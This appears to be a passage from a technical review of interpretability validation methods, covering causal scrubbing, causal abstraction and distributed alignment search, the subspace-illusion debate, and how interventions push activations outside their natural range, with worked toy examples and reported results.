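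5. On reaching the model's input, use the input chosen for that path. Run the computation forwards and score the output against the correct answer for the original reference.

The tester repeats this for many references and averages the scores.

In the example, let the reference be (5, 6, 7), for which D should output "true". The algorithm might choose (2, 9, 1) for D, because its second number exceeds 3. A then needs an input whose first number does not exceed 3, such as (0, 7, 5), and B needs one whose second number exceeds 3, such as (1, 4, 8). C gets a random input. The model should still output "true", although it never processes the original three numbers and has only the information about them that the hypothesis identifies as relevant.

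Redwood Research uses activations from random inputs, rather than zeros or averages, for the parts that are unimportant according to the explanation. This is meant to test whether the information in a part matters, not whether the model could work without that part. A random sample keeps the part's usual range of activations but breaks their connection to the current input. Miller and colleagues describe one of the circuit tests from the previous section as a simplified version of causal scrubbing. That test checks whether a connection matters but not what information it carries.

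### The percentage of loss recovered

A model's loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. Causal scrubbing compares three average losses:

loss recovered = (baseline − scrubbed) / (baseline − original)

"Original" is the loss of the unaltered model and "scrubbed" is its loss after the replacements. "Baseline" is the loss after breaking the link between the model's computation and the correct answer, for example by shuffling the answers among the inputs. A score of 100% means that the scrubbed model does as well as the original, and 0% means that it does only as well as the baseline. Like the faithfulness score for circuits, which has the same form, the score can be negative or exceed 100%.

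### A node that copies a number

Suppose a node copies a whole number from 0 to 5, each equally likely, and a later part of the network outputs whether the number is greater than 3. Let the loss be the share of outputs that change. With random replacement, the original and the replacement are both greater than 3 with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and neither is with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The output therefore stays the same 5/9 of the time, and the baseline loss is 4/9.

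| What matters, according to the hypothesis | Interchangeable numbers | Outputs preserved | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the number exceeds 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5 | All | 100% |
| Whether the number exceeds 2 | 0, 1, 2 and 3, 4, 5 | 7 in 9 | 50% |
| Whether the number is even | 0, 2, 4 and 1, 3, 5 | 5 in 9 | 0% |
| Every difference | None | All | 100% |

The hypothesis about even numbers does no better than random replacement, because the even and odd groups each contain one number above 3 and two that are 3 or less. The hypothesis that every difference matters passes trivially, because the tester can replace each number only with itself and the network runs exactly as before.

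The hypothesis that it matters only whether the number exceeds 3 also passes the test, even though the node copies the whole number and a later part of the network makes the comparison. The test shows which differences between inputs the rest of the network uses, not what the node computes. Redwood Research acknowledges that this is a weaker claim than saying the node represents the proposed feature.

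### Continuing a repeated pattern

*Causal Scrubbing* summarises two experiments on small models. One is about induction, which means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. For example, if a text contains "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", a model can predict "ley" by finding what followed "urs" earlier. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* studies induction in a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs.

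An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position to determine where to attend, then copies a value from there. In the standard account of induction, a previous-token head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it. When the current token is "urs", an induction head in the second layer attends to an earlier token marked "urs", in this case "ley", and copies it. Based on this account, the researchers hypothesized that the induction heads' query and value come directly from the tokens, and that the key comes only from the previous-token head.

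They tested the hypothesis on web text prompts that ended in tokens after which induction often helps. The model's loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213 when the outputs of its two induction heads came from other text. A score of 0% therefore means that the induction heads contribute nothing useful, not that the whole model is guessing.

| Hypothesis | Query only | Key only | Value only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
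| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Include the typical effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let the query and key use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads intact for the query and key | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| For the query, treat three heads as looking only at the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Allow for unusual behaviour by the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

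The standard account recovered 35% of the loss, much less than any of its three parts did alone. The induction heads evidently used information from more places than the account included, including several recent tokens.

Leaving four heads intact raised the score to 91%, but a hypothesis that permits fewer replacements also explains less, so the researchers looked for a more specific one. Three of the heads mostly attended to copies of the current token, so they should behave much as if they attended only to the current token. The score under this hypothesis was 86%. Allowing for cases where the previous-token head attends elsewhere, such as after certain quotation marks, raised it to 89%.

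These experiments used only part of the method. Except in the last experiment, the hypotheses specified which paths mattered but not which features they carried, and all the replacements for each prompt came from a single other text. The final score is good evidence about where the induction heads get their information, but weaker evidence about what they compute from it.

### Balanced parentheses

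The second experiment used a three-layer model that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. For example, "(())" is balanced and "())(" is not. A program can decide this by checking whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and whether every parenthesis has a partner in the right order. The model was right on 99.99% of random strings.

The first hypothesis, that two heads check the counts and a third checks the order, recovered 88% of the loss. The score rose to 93% when the researchers added that the first two heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis. They could not tell from the 88% score that the first hypothesis was missing this feature.

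The researchers then specified how the heads get their information. Scores fell to 88% with details for the count check and to 84% with details for the order check. Redwood Research reports 72% for the complete hypothesis. More detailed hypotheses allow more replacements, so small errors have more chances to affect the output.

The choice of baseline makes 72% look better than it is. Shuffling the answers gave a loss of 4.30, because the model is usually very confident and confident mistakes produce a high loss. The scrubbed model's loss was 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 0.26 would have a loss of only 0.573 and recover 87% by the same formula.

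The hypothesis still has some value, because the scrubbed model was right on 82% of strings, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss was high partly because it was as confident as the original model even when it was wrong.

In a later comment on *Causal Scrubbing*, one of its authors regretted having thought they could interpret the scores. They would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%. If it scored much lower, they could not tell whether it was mostly right with minor omissions or too incomplete to be useful.

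### Errors that cancel

Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small programs whose workings they knew. One program added four digits in a particular order. They tested 24 hypotheses about the order, and those that got more of the intermediate sums wrong generally scored worse, as they should.

Another program showed how a false hypothesis can pass. Its input was three digits followed by either 1 or −1, and the correct answer was the sum of all four numbers. The program always added 2 too many, so its average error was 2. The false hypothesis was that the last number didn't matter, which allowed the tester to replace it at random:

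| Last number | Replacement | Share of cases | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 4 |
| Either | The same number | 50% | 2 |

The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though half of the outputs changed. Scheurer and colleagues warn that such cancellation is more likely when the model performs poorly, because replacements can then improve some answers and worsen others. They recommend looking at the loss recovered on individual examples instead of the average.

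One of the method's developers replied that sometimes the average is what needs explaining. A model's output may contain random noise that doesn't affect how well it will do on new data, and comparing individual outputs would penalise an explanation for failing to reproduce this noise. That is a good reason to use averages when explaining overall performance, but an average cannot show why the model gave a particular output.

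The author also regretted presenting causal scrubbing as a test of a hypothesis rather than as a way to compute one strong prediction from it. A tester could instead choose the allowed replacements that make the hypothesis look worst. For example, always replacing the last number with 1 would raise the average error from 2 to 3 and show that the hypothesis is false.

### False hypotheses that improve the model

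A hypothesis can also smuggle the correct answer into the scrubbed run. Suppose a model plays a guessing game with two equally likely settings:

| Setting | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 points | −1 point | 0 points |
| Hard | 10 points | −20 points | 0 points |

The model can't work out the answer, which is either 0 or 1. Its best strategy, which earns 0.25 points on average, is to guess in the easy setting and say "I don't know" in the hard one.

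Another hypothesis, which is false, is that the model's output represents its guess in the easy setting and the correct answer in the hard one. Under this hypothesis, the tester may replace the output on a hard question whose answer is 1 with the output from any easy question on which the model guessed 1. Half of the replacements on hard questions will come from easy questions, and all of these will give the correct answer, so the average rises to about 2.6 points.

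A score this far above the original is suspicious in itself, but in a larger hypothesis such a gain could hide a loss elsewhere. Redwood Research describes a more ordinary version of the problem, in which a hypothesis omits the parts of a model that suppress a rule of thumb when it doesn't apply. Those parts only hurt performance on data where the rule does apply, so omitting them makes the rule seem to explain more of the model's performance than it does.

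Replacing related activations separately can also improve the score by averaging out harmful signals. In the parentheses experiment, one hypothesis about the order check scored 77%, and a more detailed version scored 84%. The detailed version scored higher because it built each replacement from parts of several strings, which diluted misleading evidence that a string was unbalanced. The researchers did not accept this as a real improvement.

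Redwood Research proposed letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis and checking whether the score changes. In the guessing game, the adversary could add that the setting matters. The tester would then replace hard questions only with other hard questions, and the extra points would disappear. Redwood had not worked out how to combine two hypotheses that redraw the model's graph in incompatible ways.

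### Vague hypotheses

The score doesn't measure how much a hypothesis explains. Scheurer and colleagues give the example of a program that compares two positive numbers by checking whether 1/x is less than 1/y. The hypothesis that this part of the program checks whether x is greater than y gets a perfect score, because the two checks always agree. The hypothesis correctly describes the result but leaves out how the program computes it.

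One of causal scrubbing's developers pointed out that this problem is limited to what happens inside a single node of the hypothesis. For example, causal scrubbing can distinguish two methods of sorting a list if the hypothesis divides one of them into steps and maps each step to a part of the model. If the model uses the other method, the replacements should disrupt its sorting. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an early version of the work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues prefer more specific explanations, other things being equal, but they don't define a measure of specificity. A tester therefore has to report both a hypothesis's score and the replacements it allowed.

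### What the dataset can distinguish

Causal scrubbing can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. If the number 3 never occurred in the earlier example, "exceeds 2" and "exceeds 3" would divide the remaining numbers into the same groups, and both hypotheses would score 100%. The problem is milder when two features usually occur together, but a hypothesis that names the wrong one may still score high.

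The dataset may also lack suitable replacements. Redwood Research gives the example of a hypothesis about a text with a particular first name at three exact positions and a particular surname at three others. Probably only one text in a large collection fits that description, so there is nothing to swap it with. Features that vary continuously cause the same problem, because two inputs rarely have exactly the same value. The researchers tried allowing approximate matches, but this raised conceptual problems they had not solved.

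### Activations from many inputs

Every replacement in causal scrubbing is computed from real inputs, but the combination of replacements may never occur in normal use. Testing the final parentheses hypothesis combined up to 51 strings in one run. Four strings fed into each of the two heads that check the counts, 42 fed into the head that checks the order (one for each position), and one supplied everything else.

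Choosing replacement activations independently for each position is especially disruptive to a head that responds to a warning at any position. Suppose 1 in 20 replacement activations carries a false warning that the hypothesis doesn't account for. If the tester chooses 40 activations independently, the chance of at least one false warning is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. In a real string, the activations all come from the same input, so false warnings might be concentrated in a few strings. The researchers saw a similar effect when they replaced each position separately, and the model became strongly biased towards answering "unbalanced".

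A low score can therefore arise because the hypothesis is missing something that matters on ordinary inputs or because the mixture put the model in a state it would not otherwise reach, and the score alone cannot distinguish the two. When a reader suggested also testing replacements that should change the model's behaviour, one of the method's authors worried that these could take the model so far from its usual inputs that a correct hypothesis would fail. The same concern applies to a run that combines 51 strings.

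Using one replacement text throughout, as in the induction experiments, limits the mixing but makes the test less demanding. It also saves computation, because the full algorithm visits each part of the model once for every path from that part to the output, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

### Low scores and later use

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of *Causal Scrubbing*, later wrote in a review of the paper that its main contribution was negative results. The low scores helped persuade Redwood Research to stop its interpretability work a few months later. He thought few other researchers had adopted the method because it was annoying to implement and made their explanations look bad. He now favours judging interpretability methods by whether they help with practical tasks rather than by how faithful their explanations are.

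Another researcher replied that explanations of small models trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under causal scrubbing. The poor results for induction and parentheses therefore don't mean every explanation fails. Those tests also mixed activations or depended on the choice of baseline, so the scores alone don't show how much of the failure came from the explanations.

Researchers cite causal scrubbing more readily than they meet its standard. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained with most of their connections set to zero, which makes their circuits easier to read. It reports that even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than a test that replaces activations with averages. The paper uses the averaging test and acknowledges that its circuits are not fully faithful by the stricter standard. The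 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to validate a circuit.

### Comparison with causal abstraction

The other approach in that survey belongs to causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm accurately describes a more complicated system. To test a proposed algorithm, researchers make matching replacements in the algorithm and the network, then compare their outputs. These replacements can change the answer. For example, to test the node that copies a number, they could run the network on 2, replace the node's activation with the one for 5, and check whether the output changes to "exceeds 3", as the algorithm predicts.

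Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave the model's answer unchanged. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that the method uses the proposed algorithm only to choose replacement inputs and never changes anything in the algorithm.

Causal scrubbing therefore can't reject the hypothesis that every difference between inputs matters. Suppose a network adds two numbers, and someone proposes that a certain node holds both when it holds only the first. Causal scrubbing would replace the node's activation only with one from an identical input, so the hypothesis would pass. A test based on causal abstraction could copy the node's activation from a run on (5, 5) into a run on (1, 2). The proposed algorithm would then give 10, but the network would give 5 + 2 = 7, so the hypothesis would fail.

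In other cases, causal scrubbing can be stricter than the usual tests of causal abstraction, because it combines activations from more inputs. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) concludes that each method it examines accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, instead ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three approaches. That ranking fits the example of the two numbers, but not hypotheses that fail only when many inputs are mixed.

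Both methods usually compare only the final output, so a hypothesis can include invented steps as long as they don't affect the answer. Jenner and colleagues consider accepting a hypothesis only if it passes every test, but they are not sure the strictest standard is right. If a network contains two copies of the same mechanism and averages their results, an explanation that mentions only one copy may account for every answer on ordinary inputs, but it will fail once a tester changes the other copy. That failure counts against the explanation only if the explanation was meant to cover such changes.

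## Searching a network for the variables of a proposed algorithm

In causal abstraction, an algorithm describes a network if making matching changes to both leads to the same output. Geiger and colleagues express activation patching, causal scrubbing and several other tests in these terms.

### Swapping one variable

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. Someone proposes that it computes S = a + b and then adds c, and that a certain group of neurons (single entries in an activation) holds S. An interchange intervention tests this proposal with two inputs, here a base of (1, 2, 3) and a source of (4, 5, 6).

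1. Run the algorithm on the source. S is 9.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but set S to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the source and save the activations of the neurons that supposedly hold S.
4. Run the network on the base with the saved activations in place of its own, and check whether it outputs 12.

The correct sums are 6 for the base and 15 for the source, so the network is unlikely to output 12 by accident. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

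If the neurons held only a, the network would output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. It would match the algorithm only when b is the same in both inputs, so IIA would be 10% if b is a random digit. If the neurons held all three numbers, the network would output 15 and match only when c is the same in both inputs, so IIA would also be 10% if c is a random digit. When the output is yes or no, guessing alone gives an IIA of about 50%.

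### Learning what to swap

A network may spread a variable over several neurons. For example, one neuron might hold S + c and another S − c. The two neurons hold 6 and 0 for the base, and 15 and 3 for the source. Copying either neuron's value from the source changes both S and c. But S is half the sum of the two neurons and c is half their difference, so a tester can take the half-sum from the source and keep the half-difference from the base. The neurons then hold 12 and 6, as they would on any input with S = 9 and c = 3.

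*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns combinations of neurons that correspond to the algorithm's variables. Training leaves the network's weights fixed and adjusts a rotation of its activations until swapping some of the rotated coordinates between inputs gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Each variable gets its own coordinates, and as Grant and colleagues explain, a further set holds whatever is irrelevant to the algorithm. The tester chooses how many coordinates each variable gets, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this too.

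In the simplest case, DAS learns one direction v of length 1:

patched = base + (v · source − v · base) × v

Here "base" and "source" are the activations from the two runs, and v · source measures how far the source activation extends along v. The patch changes the activation only along v.

The first DAS experiments found perfect alignments for two relations, equality and lexical entailment (whether one word's meaning implies another's). The representation of entailment turned out to consist of representations of the individual words, but the representation of equality did not. A perfect alignment therefore doesn't show that the network represents a variable as a single unit.

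DAS selects a direction because swapping it works, so success on the training pairs is weak evidence that the network uses that direction. Success on new pairs shows that the swap works more generally, but the network may still not use the direction in ordinary runs.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network in which this happens. It copies its input x to its output through three neurons:

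| Neuron | Value on input x | Weight in the output | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x | 0 | Disconnected: varies with the input but has no effect |
| h₂ | 0 | 2 | Dormant: could have an effect but never varies |
| h₃ | x | 1 | Carries the input to the output |

The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x because h₂ is always 0. Now take a direction made of equal parts of h₁ and h₂, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, and patch along it from a run on 5 into a run on 1:

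1. The base activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source activation is (5, 0, 5).
2. Along v, the base extends 1/√2 and the source 5/√2, so the difference is 4/√2.
3. Multiplying this difference by v gives (2, 2, 0), and adding it to the base gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5.

In every ordinary run, h₃ carries the input, and the patch left h₃ at 1. The patch picked up the difference between the two inputs from h₁ and changed the output through h₂. Patching h₁ alone would not have changed the output, and patching h₂ alone would have replaced 0 with 0. The patch still makes v seem to carry the input, which Makelov and colleagues call an interpretability illusion.

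They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", where the variable was the order of the two names. The inhibition heads pass this information to the name movers through the residual stream, a running total to which every component adds its output. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. The MLP's last step turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation have no effect on its output.

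Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name, which is the aim of the patch.

| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
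| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly helped the right name. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect. (No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so there they removed the part that the name movers don't use to decide where to attend.)

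Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences had different names, objects, places and wording from the training sentences. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. They recommend searching in the residual stream, since information passing between layers at a given position has to go through it. They also recommend checking any direction with further experiments.

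### The reply and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the same check can reject a direction everyone considers genuine. In the tiny network, patching h₃ from input 5 into input 1 raises the output from 1 to 5. If the tester first removes the disconnected part of the h₃ direction, the output rises only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

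Removing part of a direction shortens it, and that figure depends on whether the direction is then rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues did not rescale it. They write that rescaling, which Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, would make the loss even larger. In this example it removes the loss, because the patched neurons become 1, 1.6 and 1.8 and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. But the check still fails to distinguish the illusory direction from h₃. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than h₃ does, and with rescaling both keep all of it. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating its three neurons can give the illusory direction the role of h₃.

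Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They got about 85% in earlier work on another language model, Alpaca. They add that a large fall in the logit difference can mean very little. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the model's choice stays the same. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of objection in their paper by noting that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so three components with an effect this size could together reverse the choice.

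Makelov and colleagues also ran an experiment on factual recall, in which a patch made a larger GPT-2 model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction fits only the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer", and that it probably wouldn't work for other facts. This is a good objection to the factual recall experiment, but not to the one with names, which used new test sentences.

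The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for the order of the names, they got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree about what to call the result. Wu and colleagues think these directions reflect how the network represents information. In their view, activations naturally vary along directions that later layers partly ignore, so a disconnected part does not indicate an error.

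One reading of the GPT-2 result is that the MLP plays no role in the task. Another is that the MLP contains two directions that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel out, and that the patch disturbs the balance by changing only one. Both are mathematically possible, but Makelov and colleagues prefer the first because near-perfect cancellation seems unlikely to be common and because random weights give the same result. They admit that there is no settled definition of the true explanation. The strongest evidence for the first reading comes from patching the whole MLP, which doesn't depend on how a direction is divided into parts. This test shows that the MLP as a whole contributes little, but it can't rule out two directions that cancel.

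### An alignment for any algorithm

DAS normally allows only rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. A tester could transform the activations with any reversible function, swap some of the new coordinates, and transform the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with this freedom, a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five conditions:

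- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as texts and digital images do.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

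Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable in practice. They prove that the second almost certainly holds for transformers (the usual design for language models) with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce nearly every output.

The addition network illustrates the proof. Each input produces a different activation, so a flexible function can give every activation a code in which each coordinate identifies the whole input. Replacing the a + b coordinate in the code for (1, 2, 3) with the one from (4, 5, 6) gives a code that no input has. The function can map this new code back to any activation that no input produces, including one that makes the network output 12. It can do the same for every other pair of inputs, because infinitely many activations lead to each output. The alignment then passes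 every test, even if the network never computes a + b.

The function in this proof is a giant lookup table, and the successful swaps rely on activations that the network never produces by itself. Researchers can train an alignment to keep swapped activations close to natural ones, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it.

### What flexible alignments found in practice

The theorem shows that a perfect alignment exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore compared rotations with a more flexible alignment, a reversible neural network. In one task, a network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors match, meaning that the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. On a small trained network, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stored the result of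 each comparison. With the flexible alignment, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so this difference between layers disappeared. The flexible alignment reached an IIA of more than 80% even on networks with random weights.

Another experiment used two algorithms that always give the same answer. For three conditions p, q and r, one computes "(p and q) or (q and r)" and the other computes "q and (p or r)". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second, then tested both algorithms on both networks. The table gives approximate IIA in the second layer, where they had trained the networks to store the variables.

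| Network trained to use | Alignment | IIA for "(p and q) or (q and r)" | IIA for "q and (p or r)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "(p and q) or (q and r)" | Rotation | 100% | 75% |
| "(p and q) or (q and r)" | Flexible | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| "q and (p or r)" | Rotation | 65% | 100% |
| "q and (p or r)" | Flexible | 100% | 100% |

Rotations identified the right algorithm both times, while the flexible alignment could not distinguish between the algorithms. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) had already shown that several algorithms can align with the same network.

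Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on choosing the right name. The flexible alignment was nearly perfect for models with random weights at all four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's fifth condition, and the alignment itself must have supplied much of the missing computation. In the largest model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, the most flexible alignment scored nearly 100% throughout training. Rotations came close to that score only once the model was fully trained, and their score roughly followed the model's own performance.

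Training did not always find an alignment. One proposed algorithm for the vector task stored the first vector, and its IIA stayed near 50% even with the flexible alignment. With only 1,000 training examples, the alignment scored over 99% on those same examples, but with 1.28 million it never got above 55%. The reversible network was probably too small to learn such a large lookup table.

### Restricting the alignment and testing it on new data

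These results are a reason to restrict alignments to rotations, which leave most of the computation to the network. But a rotation can miss a variable that the network stores in a more complicated form. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. They find it intuitive that rotations give the more trustworthy result for Pythia, but say they can't justify this formally. Rotations may also add some computation of their own, since their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task.

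Earlier researchers had the same problem with probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network represents. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, or weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but never settled on one solution. Sutter and colleagues recommend rotations when there is reason to think the network stores a variable in a form that a rotation can recover, and otherwise some trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

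Testing on new data can help detect memorisation if the data are different enough. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, the flexible alignment no longer worked on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights, so its earlier success there had depended on familiar names. On the trained model, the flexible alignment was still perfect, and a rotation also did reasonably well.

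Makelov and colleagues found the problem with the MLP direction in GPT-2 by removing the direction's disconnected part and by patching the whole MLP. Restricting the alignment and using new names did not expose it.

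## Activations that the model never produces on its own

In the subspace illusion, a patch worked by giving a dormant neuron a value it never has in normal use. Such a value is a divergent activation, one that an intervention pushes outside the range the model produces by itself. Grant and colleagues studied how such activations arise and when they make a rerun misleading.

### How swapping values leaves the natural range

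Suppose each of a layer's activations is a pair of numbers, and the activations for one class of inputs fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle's edge. If a tester combines the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. The model never produces this pair for that class of inputs, even though each number is normal by itself.

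Grant and colleagues prove that such swaps always stay inside the natural range only if every combination of the individual values also occurs naturally. To meet this condition, a solid range must be a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates. Learned rotations don't avoid the problem, because they only change which coordinates are swapped.

Under a stricter definition of the natural range, which counts only activations that some prompt produces exactly, nearly every intervention would be divergent. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, almost certainly results in activations that no prompt would produce. The possible prompts can be listed, so their activations are separate points, and a shift from one point will almost never land exactly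 on another. The argument ignores rounding and applies to tiny shifts as well as large ones, so it can't separate harmless interventions from harmful ones. To do that, a tester needs to know how later layers respond.

### How far common methods go

Grant and colleagues measured three techniques on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: sparse autoencoders, distributed alignment search (DAS), and average-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two groups of activations.

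The researchers matched each altered activation with a natural one it was supposed to imitate. They calculated the earth mover's distance between the two sets, which is roughly how far, on average, the points in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. All three techniques produced activations that were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other, even when the interventions reliably had the intended effect on the output.

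*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng et al., 2026) reports a similar gap, using a measure of how far apart two sets of activations are in average and spread. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, sparse autoencoder reconstructions scored 6.91 against real activations, while two samples of real activations scored 2.60 against each other.

Grant and colleagues stress that these distances don't make the methods or their conclusions wrong. But a larger change makes a component's effect harder to isolate. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect includes an interaction with the unpatched rest of the model, which tends to grow with the distance between the original activation and its replacement.

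### The right answer through a silent unit

To show what can go wrong, Grant and colleagues built a small network that sorts activations into classes A and B. Each activation has four numbers, a, b, c and d, which feed into three units:

unit 1 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5

unit 2 = b − 0.5

unit 3 = a + b − c − d

Negative results become 0. The score is the sum of the three units, and the network outputs A if the score is above 0 and B otherwise.

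Each class has two natural activations. They average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B, so the average difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the class B activations changes the answer to A both times:

| Activation (a, b, c, d) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
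| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the first patched run, the whole score comes from unit 3, which no natural activation turns on. Grant and colleagues call a part like this a hidden pathway. A tester who saw only the answer might conclude that the average difference captures how the network recognises class A.

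In the second patched run, d adds 0.25 to unit 1, although d is 0 in both natural class A activations. Without that contribution, the score would be 0 and the answer would still be B. But unit 1 has the same value as for a natural class A activation, so checking whether any silent unit has switched on would catch the first case and miss the second.

### Effects that appear only in another context

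An intervention can also have a side effect that stays hidden until something else changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a context value, k, and a third possible answer, C:

A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

B = 0.25

C = unit 3 + k − 1

The highest score wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. In the first patched run, unit 3 is 0.5, so A and B tie at 0.25 and C scores k − 0.5. The network therefore answers C if k exceeds 0.75 and A otherwise. For natural activations, unit 3 is 0, so C can't win unless k exceeds 1.25.

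If k is 1, the patched run gives C, although either natural class A activation would still give A. A tester who tried the patch only with k at 0 would miss this. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in several contexts but acknowledge that trying every context is infeasible.

### When divergence is harmless

The unusual part of an activation may have no effect on later layers. If the next layer uses only the difference between two numbers, it computes the same result from (103, 102) as from (3, 2), even if the model never produces numbers above 10. Similarly, a later layer might use only a number's sign. Suppose the number is usually 5 when another variable is high and 1 when that variable is low. Replacing the 5 with a 1 while the variable stays high creates an unnatural combination, but the output stays the same because 5 and 1 are both positive.

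Whether a divergence matters also depends on the claim. Replacing (3, 2) with (103, 102) is harmless if the claim is about the layer's output, but not if it is about the separate multiplications inside the layer, which now involve much larger numbers. A tester may create a divergence on purpose to check that it doesn't affect later layers.

The small network's patch is good evidence that adding the average difference is enough to make the network answer A. That may be all someone needs to know to control a model. But explaining the model's ordinary behaviour requires knowing how it recognises class A on its own, and the patch is poor evidence about that.

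### What distance can and cannot tell

In the small network, both patched activations are about 0.87 from the nearest natural activation, but only one of them switches on the silent unit. Discarding patched activations that are too far from the natural ones would therefore not separate these two.

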